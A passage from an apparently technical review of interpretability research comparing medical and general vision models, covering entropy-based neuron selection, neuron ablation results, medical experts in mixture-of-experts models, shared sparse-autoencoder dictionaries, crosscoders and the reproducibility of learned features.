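Researchers can also look for medical features without comparing two models. In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) searched individual general models for neurons active mainly on medical input. They found such neurons, but switching all of them off lowered accuracy on medical questions in only one of the three models tested, by 3 points. Later work on newer models suggests that *MMNeuron*'s rule for choosing neurons may partly explain this small effect.

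Huo and colleagues call these neurons domain-specific because they respond mostly to one kind of input. The concepts they track may not require medical training. A neuron for lungs in a model trained on broad web images, for example, would be evidence that general training is enough to learn the concept.

### From activation rates to entropy

The study covers LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, two general multimodal models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-NeXT, CLIP's vision encoder processes the image, a small projector converts its output into a form a language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. InstructBLIP replaces the projector with a larger module, the Q-Former, which extracts image features relevant to the question.

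Huo and colleagues gave both models images and questions from five domains: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and satellite images. The models process this input as tokens, which are pieces of text or of an image. A neuron counts as active on a token if its value exceeds zero. Its activation probability in domain *i* is

pᵢ = (tokens in domain i on which the neuron is active) / (all tokens in domain i)

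Dividing each probability by the sum of all five gives shares that add up to 1. The domain activation probability entropy is the entropy of these shares, calculated the same way as the cell-type entropy in the PLUTO study but with natural logarithms.

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of medical tokens, 2% each of everyday-scene and document tokens, and 3% each of driving and satellite-image tokens. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, 0.40, gives shares of 0.75 for medicine, 0.05 each for everyday scenes and documents, and 0.075 each for driving and satellite images. The entropy of these shares is 0.90, compared with a maximum of 1.61 for a neuron equally active in all five domains.

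The formula printed in the paper uses the original probabilities, although the text describes dividing them by their sum first. This is probably a misprint, but using the formula as printed gives misleading scores. The example neuron scores 0.73, while a neuron that is active on 0.1% of tokens in every domain scores 0.03, and one that is active on every token scores 0. Both would seem more specific than the example, although neither favours any domain.

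Within each module, the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy count as domain-specific. A neuron belongs to a domain if its activation probability there exceeds a threshold, so it can belong to several domains. The method comes from research on language-specific neurons, where the threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).

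### More medical neurons than everyday ones

Both models have more medical neurons than neurons for everyday scenes. The table gives the counts at the main 1% cut-off and at the 5% cut-off that Huo and colleagues tried as a check.

| Module | Medical, 1% | Everyday, 1% | Medical, 5% | Everyday, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, vision encoder | 233 | 65 | 2,103 | 1,709 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 915 | 683 | 10,839 | 9,775 |
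| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 488 | 94 | 2,868 | 1,656 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 774 | 410 | 4,303 | 4,269 |

In LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder, medical neurons outnumber everyday ones by 3.6 to 1 at the 1% cut-off, but only by 1.2 to 1 at 5%. Many neurons also count toward more than one domain. At the 1% cut-off, the counts for all five domains across all modules of LLaVA-NeXT add up to 7,082, but 1% of the model's 454,700 neurons is only about 4,550. At 5%, the average selected neuron belongs to 2.8 of the five domains, so the selected neurons are not very domain-specific.

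Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain has many specific neurons when it is hard for the model to process, perhaps because the training data included little of it. If so, a large number of medical neurons would suggest unfamiliarity with medicine rather than knowledge of it. A simpler explanation is that everyday photographs and driving scenes share many features. A neuron for cars or trees is active on both, which raises its entropy, whereas few features of a CT scan occur in the other four domains.

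In the vision encoders, domain-specific neurons are mostly in the early and middle layers. Document neurons are concentrated near the input, which Huo and colleagues attribute to simple features such as lines and shapes. They think medical images may involve higher-level concepts such as organs. In the pathology encoder PLUTO, however, features for cell types appeared only in the later layers. Many of the medical neurons in these general encoders may therefore respond to features simpler than anatomy.

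In the language models, domain-specific neurons become scarce after a turning point in the middle layers and more common again near the output. Huo and colleagues propose that the model first aligns image features with words, then processes them in a general form, and finally produces the answer.

### Switching off the medical neurons

Huo and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by setting them to zero and measuring accuracy on questions from the same domain. The table gives the results for medicine, in per cent. The 13B model is a larger version of LLaVA-NeXT.

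| Medical neurons switched off in | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 34.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 |
| Vision encoder | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.0 |
| Projector or Q-Former | 34.4 | 34.8 | 32.4 |
| Language model | 34.5 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| All modules | 34.5 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, fell by 3 points in the larger one, and rose in InstructBLIP. The paper's abstract gives the largest change in any domain as 10%. That figure matches the results only if it means the relative fall from 42.5% to 38.5% on satellite images in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT. Some relative gains are larger, including InstructBLIP's 16% gain on medical questions, from 28.1% to 32.6%.

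The same intervention had a large effect inside the models. Switching off the medical neurons in all modules changed the last layer's output on medical input by 31% in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 19% when the same number of random neurons were switched off. In InstructBLIP, the figures were 25% and 8%. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models do not make full use of domain-specific information.

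That is plausible, because a model can have a concept without using it. In *MedProb* (2026), linear probes on the last ten layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer general model, answered an average of 82.1% of pathology questions correctly, while the model itself answered 62.4% correctly when prompted.

But the accuracy test could miss a real effect. The medical questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and InstructBLIP could lose only about 3 points before reaching that level. The models may also answer some questions from the wording alone, in which case removing image features would change little.

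The study doesn't report accuracy after switching off random neurons, so there is no baseline for judging small changes. A result from the driving domain suggests one is needed. Switching off driving neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's projector changed the last layer's output by 0.0%, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Something other than the neurons, such as randomness in generating answers, may have caused the rise and could affect the medical results too.

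### Why a "medical" neuron may not be medical

The 1% cut-off always labels the neurons with the lowest entropies as domain-specific, even in a network with random weights, so finding such neurons is not in itself a discovery. Comparing their entropies with the lowest ones in an untrained network, or with the lowest ones after shuffling the domain labels, would show whether the preferences are stronger than chance.

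The entropy score also depends on which domains a study includes. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) makes the same point about languages. Suppose the researchers had split medicine into radiology and pathology, and the example neuron was active on 30% of the tokens in each. Its entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.20, although the neuron had not changed. It might then miss the cut-off, even though a neuron that responds to both kinds of medical image is arguably the better candidate for a general medical concept.

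The datasets differ in their questions as well as their images. The medical questions may share vocabulary and phrasing that the driving questions lack, so a neuron in the language model could count as medical because it responds to the word "radiograph". The wording of the questions cannot explain the 233 medical neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder, which receives only the image. But one of those neurons could detect grey shapes on a black background, which are common in X-rays and CT scans and rare in the other four domains. As with the bright-spot detector described earlier, testing the neuron on other images, such as night photographs and stained tissue, would show whether it responds to medical content or only to this appearance.

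The rule can also miss medical concepts because it depends only on whether a neuron is active, not how strongly. A neuron that is weakly active on every image but strongly active on tumours would have nearly the maximum entropy.

### The entropy rule on newer models

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested the entropy rule with better controls, though on cultures instead of medicine. All their questions came from one English multiple-choice dataset with images from 25 cultural groups. They used half the questions to choose neurons in the language model and the other half to test the effect of switching those neurons off. They also checked whether switching off one culture's neurons affected accuracy on questions about other cultures.

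They compared the entropy rule with a margin rule, which takes a neuron's highest activation probability across cultures and subtracts the second highest. In the medical example above, the margin is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The two rules can disagree sharply. A neuron active on 90% of medical tokens and 60% of tokens in every other domain has a slightly larger margin, 0.30, but its entropy is 1.59, almost the maximum.

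The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers switched off 1% of neurons.

| Model | Entropy rule, same culture | Entropy rule, other cultures | Margin rule, same culture | Margin rule, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

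The neurons chosen by entropy have almost no culture-specific effect in any of the models. In the third model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT with a different language model, they matter more than random neurons, which lower the score by only 0.50 points, but they matter equally for every culture. In the other two models, the neurons chosen by the margin rule are much more culture-specific.

The entropy rule may have failed partly because of how Zhao and colleagues applied it. They selected the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then assigned each culture the neurons from that pool that were most often active on its questions, so different cultures could share many neurons. Images from two cultures are also more alike than X-rays and street scenes are, so the rule might work better for medicine.

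The entropy rule has worked better on sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used a version of it on a general audio model and switched off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz. This had a more targeted effect on classification than switching off 26 random neurons.

How often a neuron is active may be a poor guide to its importance. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) ranked neurons by how much they push the model towards the correct answer and how much that push weakens when the attention heads that matter for the task are disrupted. Switching off the top 1% in Qwen2.5-VL lowered performance by an average of 22% on four tasks with everyday images, compared with 8% for the most frequently active neurons and 2% for random ones. An entropy score that the paper attributes to *MMNeuron* did worse than random, but this does not test the original *MMNeuron* rule because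 the score measures how evenly a neuron switches on and off within one task.

In text-only language models, switching off the neurons most active on medical text does far more damage. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that medical performance fell by 20% after removing the top 1%, and by 62.6% after removing the top 5%. Many of these neurons may be needed for any text, because they were the most active on medical text rather than the most specific to it.

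### Medical experts in newer models

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can also look for medical specialisation in the router's choices. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in general models that process images and text with the same experts.

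ExpertLens identifies medical experts without using medical images. The router has a list of weights for each expert and selects the expert when a token's representation aligns with them. ExpertLens finds the ten vocabulary entries that best match those weights and has a language model judge whether each one is medical. An expert counts as medical if at least nine of the ten are. It found 1,103 medical experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 301 in Kimi-VL-A3B. The rule does not set the number of experts in advance, as a fixed 1% cut-off would.

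The labels are noisy, because the language model sometimes labelled fragments such as "ly" and "ness" as medical. Even so, the medical experts in Qwen3-VL were generally more active on medical datasets than on mathematics or satellite images. Marsili and colleagues also found that image patches with similar representations tended to share a dataset more than an average colour or a position in the image. Colour is therefore an unlikely explanation for the grouping, but patches from one dataset can also share non-medical features, such as texture or resolution.

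The researchers fine-tuned the medical experts on medical questions, along with the parts of the language model that all tokens share. Qwen3-VL reached 53.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% when they trained the same number of random experts instead. In Kimi-VL, the final scores were 51.4% and 46.5%, respectively. Training the medical experts is therefore a better way to add medical knowledge than training random ones. However, the researchers did not switch the medical experts off, so the results do not show how much the original model relies on them.

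Selecting experts by comparing their activity across domains again gave the best results. Final medical accuracy in Qwen3-VL was 55.5% when the researchers chose the experts that were active more often on medical examples than on other examples. It was 53.2% with ExpertLens and 52.7% when they chose the experts most active on medical examples, regardless of their activity on others.

An expert contains many neurons, which may not all have the same preference. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses importance scores to pick the top individual neurons for each domain in text-only models. With 6.25% of neurons selected, the sets from different samples of the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, and those from different domains by 15% to 24%. Most neurons with a clear preference kept it on new text. Repeating this check with several medical image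 collections would show whether medical neurons in a multimodal model respond to medicine or to one dataset.

Everyday images may be a poor basis for finding a general model's medical features. *NeuronEye* (2026) adds a sparse autoencoder trained on everyday images to a general model, to help it focus on the visual concepts relevant to a question. This lowered accuracy on medical questions from 65.3% to 63.1%, and accuracy on disease diagnosis fell by 2.8 points. The paper suggests that the autoencoder's dictionary may lack medical concepts, which could be true even if the model itself represents them.

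## One dictionary of concepts for several vision models

The experiments on pathology, CT and MRI encoders used a separate sparse autoencoder for each model. Feature 1736 in one dictionary is therefore unrelated to feature 1736 in another, and researchers have to match features between dictionaries to find out whether two models share a concept. Training one dictionary on several models at once is more direct, because each feature has the same number in every model and researchers can check which models use it. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for three general vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. A search of arXiv found no such dictionary for a medical and a general vision model. Methods for building one exist, but they can make shared concepts look domain-specific and domain-specific concepts look shared.

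### A code that has to work for every model

Earlier methods matched concepts across models post hoc. As Thasarathan and colleagues describe them, Rosetta Neurons (2023) finds image regions where units in different models respond together, and Rosetta Concepts (2024) extracts concepts from video transformers by analysing examples the transformers share. Both need a computationally heavy search that grows with the number of models.

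A universal sparse autoencoder gives each model its own encoder matrix and its own decoder matrix, but all the models use the same list of features. Each training step picks one model *i* at random and turns its embedding into a sparse code:

z = TopK(Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

Every model's decoder then tries to rebuild that model's own embedding of the same image patch from this one code, and the loss adds up the errors:

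L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼz‖

The step adjusts only model *i*'s encoder and decoder. If DINOv2's encoder activates feature 12 for dog faces, the other decoders can use the code only if feature 12 also represents dog faces for them. This pushes all the models towards the same feature numbering.

The three models were DINOv2, the vision-language model SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The dictionary had 6,144 features and was trained on the models' last-layer patch embeddings of ImageNet images. It reconstructed 77% of the variation in DINOv2's embeddings, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the ViT's. Separate autoencoders for each model reconstructed about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing a code made reconstruction less accurate. Codes from one model also reconstructed the other models' embeddings better than a constant guess would, so the models have something in common.

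The dictionary was less accurate on unfamiliar images. For the ViT, the share of variation it reconstructed fell to 46% on photographs of textures and 45% on celebrities' faces. Medical images differ from ImageNet much more than these photographs do, so a dictionary for comparing medical and general models would need to be trained on both medical and general images.

### How universal is a feature?

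Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures. For the first, firing entropy, they counted the patches on which each model activates a feature and computed the entropy of the models' shares of the total, as the PLUTO study did for cell types. They then divided this entropy by its largest possible value, so a feature scores 1 if all the models activate it equally often and 0 if only one model activates it. With two models, a feature active on 900 patches in one and 100 in the other scores 0.47.

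Entropy does not depend on which patches activate the feature. If two models each activate it on 1,000 patches but never on the same one, its entropy is still 1. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, is the share of patches activating a feature in one model that also activate it in all the other models. In this example, it would be 0.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had entropies near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, about the score of a feature that two of the three models activate equally. Few features scored below 0.2. Among the thousand features that contribute most to reconstruction, the average co-fire proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for the ViT, so even these features are active in all three models only about a third of the time.

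Few features are specific to one model, but this is weak evidence that the models themselves have few such features. A shared feature takes up the same space in the code as a specific one but lowers the error for all three models instead of one, so training favours shared features whatever the models contain. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that universal features are the most important, with a correlation of 0.89 among features that co-fire at least 1,000 times. Part of this correlation is an artifact of the measures, because a feature that is active on more patches has more chances to co-fire and also scores higher on importance.

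Some features that only DINOv2 activates respond to lines converging on a vanishing point or to tilted views. Some that only SigLIP activates respond both to an object and to its written name, such as a star and the word "star", as one might expect of a model trained on images with text. All three models learned from photographs or web images, so these differences come from the training method, the architecture or the particular collection of images. A medical and a general model would also differ in these ways unless researchers matched them.

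Later methods enforce sharing more strictly. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) add up all the models' scores for each feature and let every model use only the features with the highest totals. To test whether a feature means the same thing in two models, they compared the labels of the 50 images that activate it most in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for their rerun of the universal autoencoder. One of the three encoders in this test processed text, which the universal autoencoder was not designed for. SPARC's score also benefits from the sharing rule, since all the models must draw their top images from the same pool. The rule makes SPARC a poor tool for finding domain-specific concepts, since every feature in its final dictionary was used by all the encoders or by none.

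In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) train one dictionary shared by all the models and a private one for each model to capture whatever remains. With the same three kinds of model, the dictionaries together reconstructed 60% of the variation, the shared dictionary alone 54% and the private ones alone 11%. These figures don't measure how much the models have in common, because the training loss separately penalises the shared dictionary for everything it fails to reconstruct. With a medical and a general model, the same penalty could push medical concepts into the shared dictionary.

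### Whose feature is it?

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reads all the models together. For a medical model *M* and a general model *G*, it would compute one code from both embeddings of an image:

z = ReLU(E_M x_M + E_G x_G + b)

Two decoders then rebuild the two embeddings from *z*. Since there is only one code, a feature cannot be active in one model and inactive in the other. The difference shows up in the decoders, where each feature has one vector per model. A feature that helps to rebuild only the medical embedding needs no vector in the general decoder, and the training loss shrinks that vector towards zero:

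L = ‖x_M − x̂_M‖² + ‖x_G − x̂_G‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ (mₖ + gₖ)

Here mₖ and gₖ are the lengths of feature *k*'s vectors in the medical and general decoders. The relative norm compares them:

r = ½ [1 + (m − g) / max(m, g)]

It is 1 for a feature that only the medical model uses, 0 for one that only the general model uses, and 0.5 for one that both use equally. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive to one model if its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The table applies their cut-offs to four invented features.

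| Feature | Length in medical decoder | Length in general decoder | Relative norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.53 | Shared |
| Plasma cells | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 | Medical only |
| Crowded dark dots | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Unclassified |
| Car wheels | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.03 | General only |

Most crosscoder research so far has been on language models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

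### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues showed that the three groups can be an artifact of the loss. One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature's value is 1 and the concept contributes a vector of length *s* to a model's embedding. A decoder vector of length *n* leaves an error of (*s* − *n*)² and adds a penalty of λ*n*. The total is smallest when *n* is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is below λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a concept with a length of 1 in the medical model gets a decoder vector of length 0.8. If the same concept has a length of 0.2 in the general model, it gets no vector there. The relative norm is then 1, although the general model represents the concept at a fifth of the strength. This artifact is especially likely when a general model processes medical images, because its embeddings may vary little from one tissue sample to the next.

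The other cause is that the crosscoder can store one concept twice. A single shared feature with a length of 0.8 in each decoder adds 1.6λ to the sparsity penalty when its value is 1. A medical-only feature and a general-only feature, each 0.8 long and active on the same images, together add the same amount and reconstruct the embeddings equally well. The loss therefore does not discourage splitting one shared concept into two domain-specific ones.

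To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the other model's embeddings. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, and most of them failed the test. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a fixed average number of active features, as in the CT and MRI study, most of the features labelled exclusive passed. Under that rule, storing a concept twice uses two of the active features instead of one. They saw similar effects in language models fine-tuned for medical knowledge.

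Their test multiplies a feature's values by its direction in the chat model and checks the fit in the base model. This works because a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's coordinates. Two vision models trained from scratch have unrelated coordinates, even if their embeddings have the same number of dimensions. For a similar test, researchers would have to fit a new direction in the general model, or train a linear probe to predict the feature's value from the general embedding.

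Crosscoders can also err the other way. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many are polysemantic. Simulations with known concepts suggest that this happens when the dictionary has too few features, because an exclusive feature must then cover several concepts to be as useful as one that helps both models. A medical model's own concepts could therefore look muddled only because the dictionary was too small. The researchers reduced the problem by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and penalising them less, which left the others free to capture differences.

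In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserve some features for each model. They report the first crosscoder comparison between models with different architectures, the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In simulations, their method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than a false positive. False positives matter just as much as missed differences when deciding whether a concept is domain-specific. Reserving 5% of the features for differences also means that training will tend to fill them even if the models hardly differ.

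### The same model can yield different dictionaries

Comparing separate dictionaries avoids these problems but has a more basic one, which is that dictionaries can differ even when the model and data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small model,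 and 30% in Llama 3 8B.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found training robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier high estimates came from smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty, and both conditions increased the overlap in their tests. Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still be meaningful. One such feature was easy to describe, since it responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the second dictionary was unrelated.

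Autoencoders trained on the same vision model can also learn different features when only the seed changes. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained top-k autoencoders on DINOv2 four times with different seeds and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 between matched features. If a medical dictionary has a feature for a cell type and a general one doesn't, the seed may therefore be the reason.

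Any comparison between models needs a same-model baseline, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Suppose 40% of a medical model's features have a match in a general model's dictionary. If only 45% have a match in a second dictionary for the same medical model, differences between the autoencoders could explain almost all the mismatches. If 90% do, most of the mismatches reflect differences between the models. Both comparisons must match features by which images activate them, because vectors from different models cannot be compared directly.

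Thasarathan and colleagues lacked this baseline when they compared their joint dictionary with separately trained ones. Depending on the model, between 23% and 38% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while random vectors had none. They concluded that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge separately. But two dictionaries trained separately on the same model also differ a lot, so the low overlap may have little to do with joint training. For DINOv2, the thousand features that co-fired most had an average similarity of 0.65 to their counterparts in the separate dictionary, above the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues found between reruns. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different dictionary sizes and these features are not a random sample.

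### Making dictionaries repeatable

Fel and colleagues proposed a dictionary that changes less between runs. An ordinary autoencoder can point a feature in any direction, including directions in which no image lies. In an archetypal autoencoder, each feature's vector must be a weighted average of real embeddings. To keep this manageable, they grouped the ImageNet embeddings into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres in place of the individual embeddings. The relaxed version also lets each vector deviate slightly from that average. The table gives their results for DINOv2, where stability is the average cosine similarity of matched features across runs.

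| Method | Variation reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-k | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal, with top-k | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal dictionary is as stable as the older method and reconstructs almost as much as ordinary top-k. Some of the stability may be automatic, because the published pseudocode starts each feature at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single features could be used to identify which objects were present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal version and 81% for top-k. This is encouraging, but objects in a collage are easier to separate than cells in inflamed tissue.

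Another option is to train many dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

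The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same part of the embedding space in each run. Two maps can similarly cover the same ground with different axes, one measuring distance north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Two vision models could also represent the same group of cell types while their dictionaries divide it differently, so a search for one-to-one matches would miss the overlap. Pooling features from several runs and keeping the most repeatable ones gave a more stable dictionary that reconstructed about as much as an ordinary one.

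### An experiment on a medical and a general model

A fair test could start with four vision transformers of the same design, trained by the same method on the same number of images. Two would be trained on pathology tiles and two on photographs, each from a different random initialization. Researchers would then train crosscoders on pairs of these models, using several seeds per pair.

| Pair | Possible sources of exclusive features |
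|---|---|
| Pathology 1 and pathology 2 | Crosscoder errors, random differences in training |
| Photographs 1 and photographs 2 | Crosscoder errors, random differences in training |
| Pathology 1 and photographs 1 | The same, plus the kind of training image |

If the mixed pair had 600 exclusive features and each matched pair had 450, the kind of image would need to explain only about 150. Without the matched pairs, all 600 might be mistaken for domain-specific concepts. Keeping only features that recur when the crosscoder is trained with different seeds would remove more of the features that are exclusive by chance.

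The crosscoder's training images should be half tissue and half photographs. Some photographs should show objects that look like lymphocytes, such as heaps of dark seeds, to distinguish a lymphocyte detector from a detector of crowded dots. The researchers would also need to put the two models' embeddings on a comparable scale for each kind of image. Otherwise, shrinkage could erase the general model's weaker response to tissue.

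Gene expression could serve as the clinical reference, as it did for Vilars and colleagues. If their results hold here, plasma-cell features should be exclusive to the pathology models, and features for T cells and fat cells should be shared. Testing the crosscoder on tissue sections from patients excluded from its training would show whether a feature responds to the cells or to one slide's stain.

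For each feature that looked exclusive to pathology, one could then train a linear probe to predict its value from the general model's embedding. If the probe succeeded, the general model would encode the information but have no dedicated feature for it. If the probe failed on every seed, the concept would be domain-specific in both senses.

An easier first step would be to compare DINOv3 with MedDINOv3, which Li and colleagues made by training DINOv3 further on CT slices. Because MedDINOv3 started from DINOv3's weights, the test of Minder and colleagues might work without modification. The comparison would show which features CT training adds to a general model, but not what a network learns from CT alone, because MedDINOv3 may have kept general features that it would never have developed from scans.

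## Sparse autoencoder findings carried from natural to medical images

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders on language models and then on models of photographs. Those who train one on a medical model may borrow only the method, or they may also rely on a finding about networks, such as that sparse features are more monosemantic than units. They may also assume that a particular feature of a general model exists in a medical one and means the same thing there. The method has carried over without much trouble, but the findings hold less well, and few studies have followed a particular feature from one model into another.

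### Three findings from general models

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They scored each original CLIP unit and sparse feature by how similar its activating images are according to DINOv2, weighting images by how strongly they activate it. CLIP's best original unit scored 0.01 at every layer they tested. In dictionaries with no more features than CLIP has units, the best sparse feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In dictionaries 64 times as large, it scored 1.00. They also asked 71 people which of two sets of top images looked more uniform, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time.

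Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which rescales each unit's values to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as weights in an average over all images. If a CLIP unit's values spread evenly around zero, a typical photograph gets a weight of about a half, and the score is close to the similarity of random photographs even if the unit's top images all show dogs. A sparse feature gives most photographs a weight of zero, so those photographs don't affect its score. A score of 1.00 may also mean that a feature responds to a few nearly identical photographs rather than a broad concept.

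Sparse features also seem to generalise to new data. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on either the original embeddings or the sparse features of ImageNet photographs, then tested them on other images of the same classes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, sparse | CLIP, original | CLIP, sparse | ResNet, original | ResNet, sparse |
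|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

Sparse features helped in five of the 12 tests on unfamiliar images and hurt in seven, although Olson and colleagues conclude that such features improve generalisation. The researchers also say that more tuning might have raised the scores of the original embeddings.

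The third finding is that researchers can change a model's output by changing the value of a sparse feature, which they call steering. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder after the vision encoder of the general model LLaVA, then gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem became one about pencils. In a broader test, they asked for a one-word description of the blank image while setting each of 1,000 features in turn to a high value. The average similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the gap between mismatched pairs of images and words, at 0.185, and correct pairs, at 0.283. However, one-word answers are too short to show side effects, which turn out to be the main problem in medical reports.

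### A small gain in monosemanticity on chest X-rays

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) compared sparse features with units in MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Their autoencoder turns MedCLIP's 512 units into 8,192 features. They correlated each unit and feature with 14 diagnostic labels and computed the entropy of the correlations' magnitudes, much as the PLUTO study did for cell types.

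The average entropy was 2.25 bits for the features and 2.38 for the units. These values are equivalent to following 4.8 and 5.2 labels equally, respectively. Renzulli and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings to minimise entropy on these same images, which favours the features.

The researchers then had MedGemma, the medical vision-language model, name each feature from its top images. To test a name, they asked MedGemma which images in a new set matched it, a task where guessing would be right half the time. MedGemma was more than 70% accurate for 21 features with different names, but for only two of the original units.

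The autoencoder has 21 well-named features to MedCLIP's two well-named units, but it also has 16 times as many candidates. About 30% of its features never activate, which leaves roughly 5,700. The 21 features are 0.37% of those, and the two units are 0.39% of MedCLIP's 512. The true share of well-named features may be higher, because the count leaves out duplicate names. The sparse features also do better at the top end of the paper's accuracy curves, which are adjusted for the number of candidates. Medical features therefore seem somewhat more monosemantic than units on average, but the difference is much smaller than the scores for CLIP would suggest.

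### Blood cells from other collections

In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues tested whether features keep their meaning on new images. They trained an autoencoder on DinoBloom, an encoder for blood-cell images, using 41,906 single-cell images. They then found the images in other datasets, including one of bone marrow, that most strongly activated the same features. One feature responded to eosinophils (white blood cells with large granules) in every dataset, and another responded to lymphocytes with flower-shaped nuclei.

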